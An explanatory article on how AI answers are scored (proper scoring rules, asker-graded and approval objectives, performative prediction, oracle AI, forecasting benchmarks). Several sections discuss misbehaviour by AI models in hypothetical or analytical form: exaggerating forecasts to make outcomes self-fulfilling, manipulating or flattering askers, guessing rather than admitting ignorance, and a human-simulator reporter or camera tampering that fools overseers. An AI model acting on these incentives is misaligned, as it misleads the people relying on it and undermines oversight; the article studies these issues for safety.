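# Scoring an AI's answers against the world or against the asker's resulting understanding

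## What an answer can be scored on

To train a question-answering AI, or to compare two of them, developers need to score each answer, which may be text or a probability. The obvious method is to compare the answer with the facts. Another is to compare the facts with what the asker believes after reading the answer. A correct answer that the asker misunderstands scores well under the first method and badly under the second.

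The choice of score also affects what a capable system could gain by influencing its readers. A system that can only answer questions still acts on the world through its readers, and some scores go up when it does so in ways nobody asked for. People who work on AI safety have argued about this since at least 2008, mostly using the term *oracle AI* for such a system.

No answer to "Will it rain tomorrow?" can change the weather, but an answer to "Will this bank fail?" can affect whether the bank fails. Depositors who read that a bank is likely to fail may withdraw their money, and those withdrawals can make it fail. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this case, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank run will happen and readers consult the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw.

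### From belief to outcome

Between the AI and the facts there are several steps:

> AI's belief → answer → asker's post-answer belief → asker's action → outcome

Suppose someone asks an AI whether it will rain tomorrow. The AI's belief is the probability that its own processing assigns to rain, say 0.7. (Oesterheld and colleagues assume that an AI has explicit beliefs of this kind, but nothing guarantees that a language model's processing contains a single such number.) The answer is the text the system prints, such as "70%" or "probably, take an umbrella". The asker reads the answer and then holds their own probability of rain, the *post-answer belief*. It could be 0.7, 0.95 if the asker takes "70%" to mean "yes", or 0.4 if they trust their own reading of the sky more than the AI. The asker acts on that belief by packing an umbrella or leaving it at home, and the next day it rains or it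 doesn't.

The last arrow is present in the bank example, where it causes most of the problems, but not in the rain example, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

An answer can be scored at three points in this chain. A *world-graded objective* compares the answer itself with the facts or the later outcome. For example, it might compare a forecast of a 70% chance of rain with whether it rained. The asker's interpretation of the answer doesn't affect the score. An *asker-graded objective* compares the asker's belief after reading the answer with the facts or the later outcome, so the system scores well if the asker ends up near the truth, however the answer got them there. An *approval objective* records how much the asker likes the answer, for instance through a thumbs-up or a star rating. It doesn't compare anything with the facts, so an answer can score well even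 if it left the asker worse informed.

### Scoring a probability

World-graded and asker-graded objectives both need a way to compare a probability with something that either happened or didn't. Meteorologists faced this problem well before AI researchers did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters were "playing the system" by working out which forecast would do best under the verification scheme and issuing that one, because this was often easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a scheme that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, which he thought was difficult or impossible in general but possible for forecasts stated as probabilities.

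A *scoring rule* is a function that takes a stated probability distribution and the event that then occurs, and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the score that a forecaster expects from stating P when the forecaster's real belief is Q. The rule is *proper* if

> S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

so that no other report beats the honest one on average. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every dishonest report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea to 1952 and the word "proper" to 1968. During the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the rules became a standard approach to assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

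Two strictly proper rules are common. The *Brier* or quadratic rule takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. It is a loss, so lower is better. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses this form, while Brier himself added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every value. The *logarithmic* rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models.

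Here is the Brier rule at work. The AI believes that rain has probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, then with probability 0.7 it loses (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and with probability 0.3 it loses 0.7² = 0.49. The expected loss is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, it loses only 0.01 when rain comes but 0.81 when it stays dry, and the expected loss is 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25. In general, for a belief q and a report r, the expected loss is

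> (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for departing from the AI's belief, and it is zero only when r = q. The second term is the uncertainty in the weather as the AI sees it, which the report doesn't affect. The logarithmic rule also ranks reporting 0.7 above reporting 0.9, with expected losses of about 0.61 and 0.76 using natural logarithms. But if the AI reports a 100% chance of rain and the day is dry, the loss is 1 under the Brier rule and infinite under the logarithmic rule.

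Not every sensible-looking score rewards a forecaster for reporting its true belief. Suppose the reward is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If it believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports r, its expected reward is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest at r = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery reject this *linear score* for continuous quantities for a similar reason, despite its intuitive appeal. Plain right-or-wrong marking has a milder defect. If the forecaster gets 1 point whenever the outcome it favoured comes about, then reports of 51%, 70% and 99% all earn the same expected 0.7 points. No report earns more than the honest one, but some dishonest reports earn as much, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

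A related notion is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If claims are calibrated, about 70% of those given a 70% probability turn out true. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so those forecasts were too high. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it rains three days in ten, somebody who announces "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery therefore pair calibration with *sharpness*, how concentrated the forecasts are, and proper scores reward both. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, a constant 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, while the forecasts actually issued scored 0.19.

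Strict properness guarantees honest reports *provided the report does not change the outcome*. The inequality above assumes this by using the same Q, the probability the forecaster actually believes, on both sides, whether the forecaster reports P or Q. The assumption holds for rain but can fail for the bank, where a published forecast of failure may make failure more likely (the literature calls this *performative prediction*). The inequality then compares the wrong quantities.

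The same scoring rule can also serve either objective. It rewards accuracy in whatever it is applied to, either the AI's answer or the asker's resulting belief. Suppose the AI believes a claim with probability 0.7 and answers "70%", but the asker comes away at 0.95. The expected Brier loss is 0.21 if the rule scores the answer, and (0.95 − 0.7)² + 0.21, or about 0.27, if it scores the asker's belief. In the second case, an AI that could foresee the misreading would do better with different wording, perhaps "more likely than not, but don't count on it", if that left this asker at 0.7. Because the rule is proper, the AI expects its best score when the asker's belief matches its own, whether or not the answer literally states what the AI believes.

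### When the score pays for influence

Every useful answer changes somebody's beliefs. An AI that raises an asker's probability from 0.4 to 0.7 on the rain question has influenced them, as they wanted. A designer therefore can't want to rule out influence itself, and the important question is whether the score rewards the AI for it.

A system has an *influence incentive* when it could raise its score by changing people or events through its answer, beyond being accurate.

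*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) supplies the tools to make this precise. It represents a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with one node for the system's decision, one for its score (which the paper calls "utility"), other nodes for the rest of the world, and arrows from causes to effects. The running example is a recommender that picks political or apolitical posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing users' opinions. The designers accept the direct effect, but they do not want the recommender to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable.

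Everitt and colleagues separate the routes with a nested counterfactual. They keep the post that the user sees at its default, but give the user the opinions they would have had after seeing some other post, and ask how many clicks follow. If the number changes, the system's choice affects the score through the user's opinions, and the system may have what they call an *instrumental control incentive* over those opinions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) puts the test more plainly, asking whether the setting of this one variable would matter to the system's score if the system could set it separately from everything else its decision affects.

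The test holds the printed answer at "70%" under a world-graded objective and varies only the asker's belief, from 0.7 up to 0.95 or down to 0.1. On the rain question, the expected loss stays at 0.21 because the asker's belief doesn't affect the weather. On the bank question, if frightened depositors raise the chance of failure from 0.7 to 0.95, the expected loss on the same "70%" drops from 0.21 to 0.11. The objective therefore rewards scaring depositors, even though its formula doesn't include anyone's beliefs.

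With an asker-graded objective, the test is trivially positive on both questions, because the score measures the asker's belief and so changes whenever the belief does. An instrumental control incentive over beliefs is therefore too broad to object to here, which is why the definition of an influence incentive includes the words "beyond being accurate". On the rain question, considering that claim alone, the system does best by leaving the asker at 0.7, its own honest estimate, and gains nothing by pushing further. On the bank question, it can gain by pushing further if panic raises the bank's chance of failure along with the asker's belief. An asker at 0.7 and an asker at 0.95 can both be perfectly accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.21 when the belief and the chance of failure are both 0.7, and less than 0.05 when panic has brought both to 0.95.

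| Objective | What the score uses | "Will it rain tomorrow?" | "Will this bank fail?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-graded | The answer and the outcome | Changing the asker gains nothing | Changing the asker can move the outcome towards the answer |
| Asker-graded | The post-answer belief and the outcome | Gains come from moving the asker to an accurate belief | The same, plus gains from making the outcome more certain |
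| Approval | The asker's liking for the answer | Gains come from pleasing the asker | Gains come from pleasing the asker |

The approval objective has an influence incentive on both questions, and this incentive does not depend on the bank's depositors. An accurate answer may please the asker, but so may a flattering or reassuring one, and the score does not distinguish between them.

An incentive in this sense is a fact about the score and the situation, not a claim about motives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons a system chose its behaviour, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether the best available behaviour would benefit from control over some variable. A crude forecasting model that doesn't represent its readers can have an influence incentive on the bank question and never act on it, because it has no way to find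 the strategy, though a much more capable system might.

This is why the rain case appeals to people who worry about very capable systems. If no path runs from the asker's belief to the score, changing that belief can't raise the score, however capable or badly intentioned the AI is. The argument does depend on the diagram being correct. An answer that led somebody to tamper with the rain gauge would restore such a path.

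### Why the choice arose for oracle AI

The LessWrong wiki page *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes the idea as a regularly proposed solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. The reasoning is presumably that a machine much more intelligent than people would be dangerous if it pursued its own plans in the world, so it would be safer to build one that makes no plans and only answers what people ask. Its owners would then use its knowledge to make their own decisions.

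Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued against this proposal in a 2008 essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*. He reports that people who reinvent it tend to begin by saying that such an AI wouldn't need any goals. He replies that finding a good answer among all possible responses is already a hard search. The system has to decide what information to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow, so it needs something to aim at, whether or not one calls that a goal. The exact statement of the aim then matters a great deal. In one of his examples, a naive implementation leads to a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get fast answers that take few resources, which is roughly what one would expect from a score that counted questions answered.

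Yudkowsky's essay mostly criticizes how others would define a good answer, and it offers no scoring rule of its own. He does not deny that somebody could build an oracle, but he argues that answering questions "the way the programmers meant them" is not a natural category, and that turning this instruction into a real goal is a large part of the safety problem its proponents hoped to avoid. He also raises a difficulty that applies to any scoring rule. If the oracle considers the consequences of its answers, it had better care about them as its users do, so its designers still have to give it human values. If it doesn't consider them, it won't warn anyone that an answer is about to do harm.

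*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published in *Minds and Machines*, appears to be the first long journal treatment of oracle AI, and later work treats it as a founding text. It defines an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. According to LessWrong's summary, the paper reviews ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming a machine to *only* answer questions, and the psychological weaknesses that an oracle could exploit in its users. It concludes that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but remains potentially dangerous.

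Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, defines a good answer more explicitly and explains why it seemed an easier target than good behaviour in general. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each build different values into an AI that acted on its own. But they would all want a safe oracle to be one that stayed in its box and "answered questions accurately", so nobody would have to settle ethics first.

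That is a good argument for world-graded scoring on questions like the one about rain, where the groups can read the same gauge. The argument gets weaker as questions become more open. LessWrong's page distinguishes a *predictor*, which produces probabilities for future data, from a *question-answerer* and from an *advisor*, which works out what people ought to do, and acknowledges that an advisor needs the full set of human values. Asker-graded scoring also brings back some of the disagreement, since somebody must decide which of the asker's many beliefs count and how much. The word "accurately" doesn't settle which kind of scoring to use, because it can describe either the printed sentence or what the asker now thinks.

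The companion paper also describes how even an oracle that can output only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" could steer human development through the content of its answers, though it would need longer to manipulate anyone. To check accuracy, the paper suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then testing a random selection of the answers, chosen after the oracle has committed to them. This roughly amounts to scoring answers against the world. The paper's assessment of training by human feedback, in which people reward the responses they judge good, is harsher. Such training could teach concepts that nobody knows how to write down as rules, but it would also teach the oracle that certain responses make reward more likely, and give it reason to model in detail the people who give the reward.

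Proper scoring rules offer a way to score answers without those people. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such rules, long used to get honest reports from human experts, could serve as the objective for an oracle AI. The oracle states a probability, and the rule scores it by whether the event happens. They add that the standard results assume predictions don't affect what they predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the danger when that assumption fails. An oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true, and free to choose its wording, may word it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

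## Scoring answers against the world

A world-graded objective needs a true answer to compare with, and the source of that answer depends on the kind of question. To score a forecast, developers have to wait to see whether the event happens. For a short factual answer, such as a date or a name, they keep a reference answer. For a long text, such as a biography, a checker has to split it into claims and look up each one.

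Forecasts are the simplest case. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a way to train language models on real events. The model sees nothing from after a chosen date and gives a single probability. A separate *resolver* with access to later information then determines the outcome. In general, a resolver is any person, record or instrument that settles the true answer for scoring. Only the probability is scored, so a persuasive explanation can't improve the model's score. For the same reason, the score doesn't distinguish a forecast based on good evidence from a lucky one unless it is averaged over many questions.

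Reference answers work when a question has one right answer that fits in a few words. If answers must match the reference exactly, "NYC" is marked wrong when the reference is "New York City". Saying that a bridge opened "in the 1930s" also earns no credit against a reference answer of 1937, even though it tells the asker something true.

Long texts are harder to score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but add that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods in something like a biography. Suppose each claim in a biography has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the rest. A text of five claims then has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and a text of twenty claims only 36%, so all-or-nothing marking favours writers who say less. Scoring the share of true claims removes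 that pressure, but a writer can raise the share by adding claims that nobody could get wrong. Neither method penalises omissions, so a leaflet about a medicine could get full marks under both while leaving out the one dangerous interaction.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests of language models mark each response right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models *hallucinate*, or produce plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

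A blind guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of scoring the point, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so even a weak guess is the better policy. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Such marking also distorts comparisons between models, because if two models know the same things, one that always guesses ranks above one that admits its ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with some hallucination in it.

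"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination partly to marking and partly to how models are first trained. Models first learn to imitate a huge body of text, and this stage produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, then according to the paper, the resulting model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain in those cases, but right-or-wrong marking discourages abstaining.

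A penalty for mistakes repairs this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earn 0. A model that is right with probability p then expects

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering pays exactly when the model's confidence exceeds t. A mistake costs 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, which is actually the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds). A model that is 70% sure would then expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 from answering and should abstain, while a model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. Right-or-wrong marking is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right is enough.

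Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question also state its threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more often scores better under a small penalty, while one that abstains more often scores better under a large penalty, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them. If the question states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering or abstaining accordingly. Someone still has to pick t, ideally to reflect the harm a mistake does in real use, but Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical because the harm varies with the task and the users.

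The penalty also reveals less about the model's confidence than a stated probability would. If the model answers at t = 0.75, the tester learns only that its confidence is above 75%, and has to repeat the question at other thresholds to learn more.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A more direct method is to have the model state its confidence and score that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever earned reward. The usual reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. They subtracted a Brier penalty:

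> reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its expected reward by giving answers it knows to be wrong with q = 0, even though this makes the Brier penalty vanish. If an answer is right with probability p, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. They also point out that the logarithmic rule lacks this property. If it replaces the Brier penalty (with natural logarithms), the expected reward is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a reward of exactly 0. A model that was 60% sure of its best answer would therefore do better to give a wrong one deliberately and state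 zero confidence in it. Both rules are strictly proper, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and this matters when a developer adds it to another reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. Ordinary right-or-wrong training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers (the *expected calibration error*) was 0.37. Since the model was wrong 37% of the time, that is about the gap it would have had if it had claimed near-certainty on every question. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was almost the same at 62.1%, and the gap shrank to 0.03.

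The improvement carried over only partly to other material. On six datasets not used in training, the gap was 0.40 for the untrained model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the Brier penalty. A model that is off by 21 percentage points on average is still a poor guide to its own reliability. Developers can also get much of the benefit on familiar questions without changing the reward. A separate classifier, trained to predict when the ordinary model would be right, had a gap of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but this approach requires training and running a second large model.

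### Training on events as they resolve

Forecasts are noisier training material than reference answers. If a model gives rain a 70% chance and the day is dry, that single outcome can't show whether the forecast was wrong. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, nevertheless trained a model with 14 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, using the negative Brier score as its reward. They took 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events, and later added 100,000 questions generated by a program. They gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date and showed it each question only once, in chronological order, because it would have memorised the outcomes by a second pass.

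Their test set was 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Lower is better in both columns:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket's prices at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The trained model beat o1 by a small but statistically significant margin, and the betting crowd beat both comfortably.

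Turtel and colleagues found that a strictly proper reward doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts. The standard training algorithm samples several forecasts for each question and divides their rewards by the spread within that question. This division shrinks the rare, large penalties for confident mistakes, which are needed to train the model to be cautious. Trained this way without other safeguards, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press conference, it described the chance as "almost zero" and then submitted 0.000. Training without the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the resulting model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence.

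That model could use only the headlines it received. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains an agent that searches for its own evidence, also with a Brier-type reward on Polymarket questions. It keeps only questions whose market price was between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which excludes those the crowd already considered nearly certain. It also uses only events later than the base model's release, so the model can't have read the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on a live stream of questions, with rewards that arrive as the events resolve. A published forecast could still affect the event when the question is live, unlike with old questions.

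### How well AI forecasters do now

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In the cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, entrants predict things such as the price of Brent crude and whether any American state will restrict data centres. Other AIs came second and fifth. A developer in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about the next four months.

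Metaculus also pits its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing the best bots matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

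The comparison with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, is more disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's own benchmark. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and bridged the gap by extrapolation, which it acknowledged grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, unlike in their normal practice. It also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices, because an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had produced forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026),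 a pseudonymous forum author, recomputed the benchmark's results on market questions and found that none of its 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat the market price they had been given.

A world-graded score is indifferent to copying, because an accurate price earns the same whether the AI worked it out or read it. Copying matters to an asker who could have looked up the price and wanted to know something more. Still, at least one sceptic has changed his mind. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now thinks that they are close. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

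The contests show that scoring answers against the world can rank forecasters, human or artificial, on questions that nobody could have looked up. They are not strong evidence for training on outcomes in particular. Hindustan Times reports that these bots run on the same general-purpose language models as the rest of the industry, and that the best of them add techniques such as combining models from several firms.

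### Who decides what happened

In all of these set-ups, the AI is scored against what a resolver records about the event. Under a proper scoring rule, its best report is therefore the probability that the resolver will record a "yes". This equals the probability of the event only if the resolver makes no predictable mistakes. If an AI is 90% sure that tomorrow will be dry, but has learned that a lawn sprinkler wets the rain gauge every night, it gets its best expected score by putting the chance of rain close to 100%.

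Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may occasionally mark a wrong but confident bluff as correct. Four of the ten benchmarks they examined use such graders.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a deeper problem with human graders. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions make the footage look good by tampering with the cameras. The predicting model may well contain information about the tampering, so the designers train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the model's internal state. In the running example, the question is whether a diamond is still safely in its vault.

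People supply the training answers by watching the footage and saying what they think happened. Two kinds of reporter would do well on those answers. A *direct translator* reads the internal state and reports what is true according to it. A *human simulator* works out and reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. As long as people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and so get the same scores. But if a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

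*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a lay account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if the training answers contain no mistakes, training gives the AI no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they think is true. If the answers do contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator. For example, if something fooled the labellers in 10 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

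The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for solutions. A human simulator gives the same answer in any two situations that look alike to a person, so one idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the internal state. The center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick arbitrarily among the possibilities that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary more without being any more truthful.

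With human labels, the score compares the answer with the labeller's belief. This is closer to an approval objective with a careful, well-informed approver. It differs from an asker-graded objective, which would compare the asker's belief with the facts. Relying on the labeller's belief matters more for some questions than for others. A labeller can look up the boiling point of ethanol, which makes the label nearly as reliable as a measurement, but nobody can look up whether a complicated engineering plan is safe. If labellers read the AI's answer before they decide, a persuasive answer can also change the label.

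### Pressure on the resolver

People who stand to gain from a score have already tried to change the record it is based on. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile exploded in open ground outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported the impact on its live blog. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The market's rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted, even if the pieces landed and did damage.

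Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes what followed. Strangers wrote to ask him to replace the missile in his report with interceptor fragments. A forged screenshot circulated that showed him agreeing. Someone offered another journalist, an acquaintance, a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian to make the change. Then a man who said Fabian was about to cost "us" $900,000 sent death threats that included details about his family. Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), running a *Washington Post* story based on an interview with him, adds that the threats frightened him enough that he at least considered revising it. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

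The human bettors behind this failed, but they had the same incentive to influence the outcome that a forecasting system would have on a live question. They could not undo the explosion, so they targeted what was easiest to change, a live blog, where one sentence might have been enough to alter the recorded outcome. Turtel and colleagues and *Do Your Own Research* both take their training labels from the same market. Their models learn from questions that have already resolved, so a forecast made during training comes too late to change the record.

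### Questions that resolve too late or never

Training on outcomes requires outcomes that arrive fairly soon. *Do Your Own Research* sets its forecast dates between 7 and 90 days before resolution. Someone who asks how a pension reform will affect poverty in 2060 gets an answer from a system that has never been scored on a similar question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists long-range forecasting among the field's unsolved problems, because neither researchers nor gamblers want to wait fifty years for a result. The ideal test would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then have it forecast them.

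Using whichever questions have resolved so far introduces a bias. "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve in 2026 only if the answer is yes. A dataset of such questions that resolved early would contain only yeses, and a model trained on it would learn to overestimate how likely events are. To keep this bias out of their test, Turtel and colleagues included only questions whose original closing date had already passed.

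Questions about causes never resolve. Astral Codex Ten's example is whether electing Democrats harms the economy. Observers see only the economy that follows the actual election result, not the one that would have followed the other result, so a prediction market has no outcome to pay out on. The Forecasting Research Institute is working around this with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing and watch what follows, so causal questions have true answers within the game. It is unknown whether an AI that does well there would also do well on real economies.

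Many other questions can't be checked against an event, even a simulated one, such as whether a contract is fair or which of two historical explanations is more convincing. Developers can leave answers to these questions unscored or ask people to judge them. If people judge them, a system that predicts the judges' opinion will score at least as well as one that reports its own.

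## Predictions that change what they predict

In performative prediction, announcing a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps to make itself true. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of people who hear a forecast of high inflation and may buy goods early, before their savings lose value, which pushes prices up. A forecast can also be *self-defeating*. If a traffic service predicts a jam on one road, drivers take another road and the jam never forms. The term "performative prediction" comes from a 2020 machine-learning paper by Perdomo and colleagues, though economists were already studying such forecasts in the 1950s.

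The classical theory of proper scoring rules excluded these cases by assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

### How a score based on outcomes can reward influence

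The bank run is one case in which a world-graded objective rewards influence. The general argument goes like this:

1. The score depends on the outcome.
2. The outcome depends on what people do.
3. What people do depends on the answer they read.
4. So a system that picks whichever answer scores best, counting all the effects of that answer, gains by moving the outcome.

In world-graded scoring, the score depends on the outcome by definition. Questions differ in whether people's actions affect the outcome and whether the answer affects those actions.

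The conclusion also needs a system that can work out how readers will respond and that chooses its answer with this in mind. Oesterheld and colleagues assume as much. In their model the forecaster knows a function f, which gives the true probability of the event for every report it could make, and the designer of the score doesn't know f. (Some training methods don't reward the effect of the answer on the outcome, and forecasts trained with them can settle on accurate values instead.)

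The last thing the argument needs is that some outcomes score better than others even when the forecast is honest. This is true of the usual proper scoring rules. For a report r and a true probability q, the expected Brier loss is again

> (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Honesty removes only the first term. If the report affects q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

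### A worked case

Suppose that the true probability of some event responds to the report r as follows:

> f(r) = 0.7 + 0.2(r − 0.7).

Raising the forecast by ten percentage points makes the event two points more likely. If the AI reports 0.7, the true probability is 0.7, so 0.7 is a *fixed point*, a prediction that is still accurate after it has influenced the event. It is the only fixed point here, and an honest forecaster would report it.

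Let x be the amount by which the AI exaggerates, so that r = 0.7 + x. The true probability is then 0.7 + 0.2x, and the report misses it by 0.8x. Putting both into the formula for the expected loss gives

> (0.8x)² + (0.7 + 0.2x)(0.3 − 0.2x) = 0.21 − 0.08x + 0.6x².

The slope of this expression is −0.08 + 1.2x, which is zero at x = 0.08/1.2, or about 0.067. The best-scoring report is therefore about 0.767. It raises the true probability to about 0.713 and lowers the expected loss from 0.21 to about 0.207.

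The term −0.08x is the first-order gain from making the event more predictable, and most of the term 0.6x² is the penalty for inaccuracy. When x is small, x² is much smaller, so a slight exaggeration always improves the score. Exaggerating by one point improves it by 0.0008 through the first term and worsens it by 0.00006 through the second.

Here the distortion is modest. The forecast is about five points too high, the event becomes about one point more likely, and the AI reduces its expected loss by little more than 1%. But the distortion grows quickly as the response gets stronger. If the multiplier is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the best report under the Brier rule is 100%, while the true probability is only 82%. The logarithmic rule is less prone to this, because a forecast of 100% risks an infinite loss. Under that rule, the best report for a multiplier of 0.2 is about 75%, when the true probability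 is about 71%. For a multiplier of 0.4, it is about 85%, when the true probability is about 76%.

### The bank run

With a stronger and less regular response, there can be several fixed points. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a run is

> f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

where r is the probability that the newspaper's AI announces. The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate if the AI makes it. The middle one is a tipping point. If the AI announces 0.5, readers are reassured enough that the true probability is a little lower than that, about 0.48. If it announces 0.7, they worry, and the true probability is about 0.72.

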